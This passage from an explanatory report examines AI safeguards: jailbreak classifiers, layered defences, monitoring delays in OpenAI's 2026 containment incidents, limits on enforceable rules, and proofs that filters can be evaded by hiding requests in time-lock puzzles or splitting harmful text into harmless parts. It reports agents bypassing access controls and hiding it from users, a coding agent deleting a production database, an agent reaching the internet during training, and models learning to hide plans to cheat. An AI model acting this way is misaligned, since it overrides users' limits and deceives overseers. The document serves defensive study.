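| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

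(A serious jailbreak got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.)

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the final system with the most compute-intensive one in the table. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the earlier design. If that design adds about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as it did in 2025, the final one adds less than 1%.

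The final system wrongly refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, compared with 0.073% for the earlier design when it ran under the newer conditions. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but this overstates the improvement because the 0.38% came from different classifiers and a different sample.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. If its true rate of serious jailbreaks were the same as that of the two-stage system without a probe, there would still be a 48% chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts, so the lower rate in the last row could be luck. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

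### A classifier has the same weakness

A content classifier is also a language model fine-tuned on examples, so it shares the problems of refusal training. For example, it can misjudge unfamiliar requests, and attackers can search for its mistakes.

A classifier still has some advantages over the model it protects. It has only one job, so an attacker can't exploit a conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm. Its developers can retrain it in response to a new attack without risking changes to the chatbot's other behaviour. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, larger classifiers and more training data gave better protection.

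These advantages make attacks harder but don't rule them out. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside their reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that lacks a probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute has since automated some of that work. A developer can reasonably say that a classifier makes attacks slower and more expensive, but not that it will block all dangerous text.

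### When layers multiply and when they don't

Developers often combine refusal training, classifiers and monitoring, in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses. For two layers, A and B, the chance that an attack gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses, given that A missed}).$$

If two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, B misses 10% of the attacks that get past A, so only 1% of all attacks get past both. If B misses exactly the attacks that A misses, 10% get past both, and B adds nothing.

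Real layers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 2% of attacks beat every layer, perhaps because all the training data lacked examples in some language. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, and on the other 98% the layers fail independently. The share $s=0.02$ then sets a floor. With $n$ layers, the share of attacks that get through is

$$s + (1-s)\,q^n, \qquad q = \frac{0.1-s}{1-s} \approx 0.082.$$

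| Layers, each missing 10% | Independent failures | 2% of attacks beat every layer | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 10% |

A company that assumed its three layers fail independently would expect one attack in 1,000 to succeed, but about one in 50 would. Adding more layers of the same kind would hardly help, but adding one that handled the neglected language could help a great deal.

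Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added on a sample of prompts from their testers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, then adding an input classifier cut it to 2% and an output classifier to 0.5%. The input classifier stopped six out of seven attacks that had beaten refusal training, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. These figures don't show whether the two classifiers fail independently, because they don't include how often the output classifier misses attacks that the input classifier catches. The testers had often reworded questions to seem innocent, which may make refusal training look weaker than it is and probably explains why even the model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16%.

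Cunningham and colleagues provide more direct evidence from about 7,000 exchanges with human attackers. The probe's scores were less closely related to those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores were to each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked much better than either alone, while combining two classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe reads the chatbot's activations and the classifier reads its text, which probably explains why they make different mistakes despite being trained on much of the same data. By contrast, the monitor in IH-Challenge was a second copy of the model it checked, so the two probably share more blind spots.

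Layers of protection are less likely to fail independently against an adaptive attacker, who looks for inputs that get past all of them. A company can also choose to remove several layers at once, as OpenAI did for its July test, leaving the sandbox to provide much of the protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises testing safeguards both separately and together, because safeguards that work alone can fail in combination.

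### What monitoring can and can't catch in time

Monitoring records and reviews what a model does so that someone can intervene. For damage that builds up steadily, a rough formula is

$$\text{damage} = \text{damage per second} \times (\text{time to detect} + \text{time to decide} + \text{time to stop}).$$

OpenAI's next containment failure, on 20 September 2026, gives real values for these times. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that an agent in training got limited internet access through a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours.

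That was far better than in July. Still, an agent copying one file a second could have taken 900 files before anyone noticed and about 9,000 more before the work stopped. Most of the delay came after the alert, so better detection would have shortened it only slightly. Under the policy OpenAI published in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a critical alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, they missed the target by a wide margin.

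OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. It also built Control Room, a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include an off switch in a program. If Control Room fails, output from frontier research models also stops. Work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

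Fast monitoring is most useful when harm accumulates slowly or people can undo it. If an agent's first action deletes the only copy of a database, stopping it 35 seconds later is too late. To prevent that loss, the company needs a permission check beforehand or a backup that the agent can't reach.

#### Finding ten bad runs in a million

Monitoring everything produces far more records than people can read. Suppose a company has a million agent runs a day, and ten involve something dangerous. A detector that uses little compute catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless runs, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. If a more accurate model then dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps eight of the nine real cases, people have about 108 runs to examine instead of a million, but the two stages together miss two of the ten dangerous runs.

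OpenAI uses more stages than this. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. All the automated stages rely on trained models, so they can share blind spots, as classifiers can.

Some models are also easier to monitor than others. If a model writes in its reasoning that it plans to cheat, a monitor can read the plan before the model carries it out. During training and before release, OpenAI therefore tests how easy a model is to monitor. Developers have to be careful how they use what they find, because a model penalised for openly planning to cheat may learn to hide the plan and cheat anyway.

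### OpenAI's layers in November 2026

On 18 November, OpenAI described how its mix of safeguards changes as a model moves from training to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. In the table, alignment means training the model to act as its developers intend.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
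| Use by employees | For real work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations have access | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI does not yet consider alignment alone enough to prevent harm from models during research. These models may not have finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes run them at unusually large scale, in one case with 10,000 agents working on a mathematical problem. OpenAI contains them with three barriers: a sandbox that limits their permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

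OpenAI employees then start using the model for their own work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before giving employees access, it tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions. It also adds the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public. By default, employees who use its coding agent, Codex, must also run a program that reviews potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

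After public release, people who want to cause harm can also use the model. OpenAI adds tests by outside experts and limits some cyber and biology capabilities to people it has vetted. It investigates suspicious activity afterwards, which can reveal a pattern across several accounts that no single conversation would show.

Isolation is a main protection only in the research stage, because in later stages the model is given access to things a sandbox would block. At those stages OpenAI depends much more on training, classifiers and monitoring, which can lower the risk but can't guarantee safety.

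## Which rules can be enforced from outside, and which depend on training

Code can guarantee that payments stay within a limit, but no classifier can yet guarantee that a chatbot never gives dangerous advice. Better engineering could narrow that gap, but some of it is due to differences between the rules themselves.

### Rules with a point of no return

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and most reference monitors work this way. Schneider proved that such a rule has to meet three conditions:

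- The monitor can judge each run of the program on its own, without knowing what the program would have done in other circumstances.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Together, these conditions mean that every forbidden run has a point of no return. If a run consists of the steps $s_1, s_2, s_3, \ldots$, then

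$$\text{the run breaks the rule} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } i, \text{ every run that begins } s_1 \ldots s_i \text{ breaks it.}$$

Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, a term that predates AI safety and is unrelated to it. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. Ravindran and Deochake use rules of this kind for agents, because network access may be fine for a weather query but dangerous once the agent has read private data. Their rules classified all 20 of their test scenarios correctly, but did substantially worse without the parts that dealt with combinations of actions.

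A rule must have a point of no return to be enforceable from outside, but that isn't enough. "Never keep a customer waiting for more than 60 seconds" has one, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the agent, because the customer would still be waiting.

The table applies Schneider's test to six rules that a shop might give its agent.

| Rule | When a violation shows | What outside software can do | What depends on the model |
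|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete this table | At the delete command | Refuse the command | How often it tries |
| Send no email after reading the payroll file | At the first email after the read | Block the email | How often it tries |
| Reveal nothing about our budget to suppliers | One run may not show it | Enforce a stricter rule | Discretion, if the stricter rule is impractical |
| Answer every complaint | Never, since an answer could still come | Pass unanswered complaints to staff | Whether the answer is any good |
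| Do not mislead the customer | Often at no definite point | Check prices and dates against records | Almost everything else |
| Do not help someone plan harm | Often outside the conversation | Block some harmful text, with errors | Most of it |

Even the rules in the top row need care. An agent that can't delete the shop's table might still overwrite every entry in it, which would be just as bad. Schneider gives a similar warning about the rule on sending messages. A program may have many ways to send one, and the monitor has to cover them all.

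The budget rule fails the first condition. Suppose the agent offers a supplier £9,000. The offer reveals the budget if the agent always offers the most that the shop can afford, but it reveals nothing if the agent would have offered £9,000 whatever the budget was. The two runs can look identical, so a monitor that sees only one run can't tell which case it is seeing. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing to suppliers after reading the budget", but this also blocks harmless messages. The FORGE monitor's rules about tainted data are likewise enforceable because they are stricter, and they also block some harmless actions.

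The rule about complaints is never irreversibly broken, because an agent that hasn't answered yet still could. But in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that monitors that can hold back a program's actions or insert their own can enforce some rules that require something to happen eventually, as well as rules that forbid something. In the shop, software could pass a complaint to a member of staff if the agent closed the conversation without answering it.

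The last two rules are even harder to enforce from outside. "This kettle is half price" misleads a customer if the agent stops there, but not if the next sentence is "when you buy two". A monitor needs a test that a program can compute, and no program can check every claim against everything the customer needs to know, even when a statement is plainly misleading. For the rule about planning harm, the difficulty is that a question about when a building closes could come from a visitor or a burglar. If their conversations are identical, a monitor with access only to the conversation can't distinguish them.

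### Asking nicely

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) offers companies a more practical way to sort their rules. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, rates each policy on how concrete it is and how firmly the chosen mechanism enforces it. Where in the system the enforcement happens is a separate question.

| | Soft enforcement, by a model | Hard enforcement, by ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
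| Concrete rule, such as "never delete this database" | Possible, but a poor choice | The right choice |
| Fuzzy rule, such as "don't flatter the user" | The best anyone can do at present | Not available |

Baracaldo's main warning concerns the top left cell. Because language models follow written instructions, a developer can put any rule into a system prompt, which can look like enforcement. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Restricting the agent's database permissions would have been an ordinary and much firmer safeguard.

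Agents can break such instructions even when nobody attacks them. Baracaldo cites *Agent Meltdowns*, in which Jha and colleagues gave agents simulated errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs where agents encountered such an error, they then did something dangerous, such as bypassing access controls. In over half of these cases, they never told the user.

The prompt should still state the rule, because an agent that knows it can't delete the database can plan with that limit in mind. Baracaldo accepts prompts as guidance but objects to relying on them when a permission check is available.

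The framework is less exact about what makes enforcement firm. Baracaldo mostly contrasts deterministic mechanisms with random ones, but a deterministic classifier can still be wrong. A permission check is firmer because an engineer can read it.

Many fuzzy rules also have a concrete part that code can check. Baracaldo's example is a ban on hateful speech, where a fixed list of forbidden words can work alongside a trained model that judges the rest. Similarly, for the rule "Do not mislead the customer", code can compare every price in a reply with the price list, so the model is responsible only for the vaguer ways of misleading someone.

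### Why harmful text is the hard case

A harmful answer is just text, so software has no separate action to block. Any damage depends on who reads the answer and what they do next. A filter therefore has to judge what the text means and how someone could use it.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish rules about a text's form from rules about its meaning. A validator can enforce a rule about form, such as "contains no word from this list", but they prove that a filter that checks only the output can't always enforce one about meaning, such as "does not explain how to commit tax fraud".

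Their proof starts from the fact that a text can carry the same content in a different form. Suppose that a user and a model share a reversible way of rewriting text, and that the filter doesn't know what it is. For any harmful text $x$ and any harmless text $y$, some reversible rewriting $g$ gives

$$g(x) = y.$$

The filter can't distinguish an innocent answer $y$ from a harmful one rewritten as $y$. If it must block harmful content in every form the user could read, it has to block everything; the only other consistent policy is to permit everything.

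This proof relies on strong assumptions. The model must apply any rewriting without mistakes. Models in 2023 often couldn't do this, although Glukhov and colleagues expected tools to help. The filter must also have no access to the request. The newer Constitutional Classifiers read the whole exchange and use the chatbot's activations, so the proof doesn't cover them.

#### Harmless parts, harmful whole

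Glukhov and colleagues' other argument applies even to a filter that judges every single answer correctly. Write a harmful text $w$ as a set of parts $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that joins them:

$$w = S(e_1, \ldots, e_n).$$

Each part may be harmless on its own. Ransomware, for example, contains functions that also have ordinary uses. If someone gets each part in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives $w$. Blocking every part would also keep programmers from getting those functions for legitimate work.

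How much this helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows. For example, someone could get a harmful text from a chatbot one letter at a time, but only by already knowing which letters to ask for. The danger is greatest when an attacker understands the overall plan and lacks only the pieces. Monitoring across conversations and accounts could catch some of these attempts, but not if the attacker gets the pieces from several companies.

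A developer could still provide some protection by limiting an email assistant to pre-approved sentences with blanks, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]". The developer could check every sentence in advance, but the assistant would be far less useful than a chatbot. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend access control, so that a tool acts only on instructions from sources with enough authority. They conclude that developers should manage harmful output as a security problem rather than expect a better classifier to solve it.

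#### Filters weaker than the model

Companies want filters that need much less computation than the model they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that this difference can itself be a weakness. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind asks for the value of

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

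where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help. The maker knows the primes and can use a shortcut.

For example, if $p = 5$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the solver squares ten times, working modulo 55, and gets 16. The maker's shortcut is to replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ with 24, its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1) = 40$. Since $2^{24}$ also leaves 16 after division by 55, the maker gets the same answer in about five multiplications. If $t$ were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, but the maker's exponent would still be below 40.

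A prompt that looks ordinary can contain a harmful request hidden in a time-lock puzzle. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and read the request, but a much faster filter doesn't have time to. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals.

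The model in the proof is artificial, because it solves hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept this, but point out that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks, including a 2016 theft of over $60 million from contracts on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Their theorem shows that no fast filter can work for every possible model, but it doesn't show whether or how often a particular filter fails on a particular chatbot.

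Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that read the output, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof assumes that neither the model nor the filter can measure harm directly, as with the long-term effects of a complicated business plan. They note that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. A refund over £100 is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not rule out the shop's gateway.

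The result about prompts would not apply to a filter as capable as the model, but developers would then have to make sure that the filter itself was trustworthy. The proofs also don't cover filters that read the model's activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. Their results give that view some support for text whose harm is hard to assess. The claim would be too strong for actions, because a payment limit works without any judgement about the reason for the payment request.

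### When the attacker runs the model

Outside checks also work only if the person running the system wants them there, and someone running an open-weight model may not. Forkast notes that people can copy Kimi K3, a 1.4-terabyte open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and run it on computers with no outside connection. Nobody could then monitor its use.

A shop that uses an open model as its own agent can enforce its refund limit as well as it could with a closed model, because the shop controls the gateway. But if the person running the model wants to cause harm, they can remove the filters and train away the refusals. Checks on systems that belong to someone else still work, because removing a model's safeguards doesn't change the permissions on a bank's server.

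In a test by British and American government evaluators, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, according to TechInformed. The evaluators estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. The Decoder reports that the model helped with offensive hacking tasks without objecting. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code, according to NIST. The Decoder puts the average for leading American models at 76.2%. The more capable models were closed, so their developers can keep filters in place.

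#### Leaving dangerous material out

If neither filters nor refusals will survive an open release, a developer can try to make the model less able to help with harmful requests. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. It also trained a version without those cuts, so the two versions can be compared on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

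| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, K3. Without the cuts, it would have gained 57 points over K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain.

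One likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The cuts may also have come too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts probably applied to that later training, and the model would have kept anything K3 had already learned about hacking from its pretraining data.

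Removing material earlier might work better, especially for knowledge that a model can't easily work out from general skills. An attacker would then have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which is probably harder than removing refusals. But removing it would also make the model less useful to people who defend computers. And as the DeepSeek figure shows, one company's restraint does little to stop an attacker who can download a more capable hacking model from another.

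### The case for trained judgement

Many security researchers treat the model as untrusted. They assume that it will at some point try the worst thing its permissions allow, and they design the permissions so that the result is bearable. With this approach, nobody needs to know why the model failed. The same database permission stops an agent whether an attacker has fooled it, it has made a mistake, or its training has given it bad aims.

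Model developers have a different problem, because no exact rule covers most of what a general assistant does. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles for Claude with a constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five broad values and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. It argued that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover.

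A document can't show that a model behaves as its developer hopes. But Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with ethical reasoning improved Claude's behaviour far more than examples of the right action alone, which is some evidence for the approach. And a permission check can't replace judgement for the burglar's question about closing times, or for a customer who asks about a dangerous dose, so the choice in those cases is between a model with good judgement and one with poor judgement.

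Firm rules can also do harm in cases their author didn't expect. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent with one rule against sending email and another requiring it to alert an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. Code that enforces the ban without exception would block the alert. Hospitals face a similar problem with medical records, and some let an emergency doctor override the normal restrictions.

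The two camps partly agree. Baracaldo accepts that soft methods are the best available for a rule such as "don't flatter the user". Anthropic keeps a few firm rules for especially dangerous cases. It also wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, because training may have left the model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. OpenAI likewise expects its models to use judgement within fixed boundaries and under human oversight. Both companies therefore plan for the possibility that their training will fail in some cases.

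Training can also make monitoring more useful, because a reviewer can learn more from an agent that reports its actions honestly.

People still disagree about how much usefulness to give up for a firmer limit. The answer depends on the work and on how bad a failure would be. Sometimes a company can avoid the choice by enforcing part of a rule outside the model and leaving the rest to training. In Baracaldo's example, the gateway could block all email except a fixed message to the user's chosen emergency contact. The agent could not then leak information through the wording or email anyone else, but it would still have to recognise the emergency.
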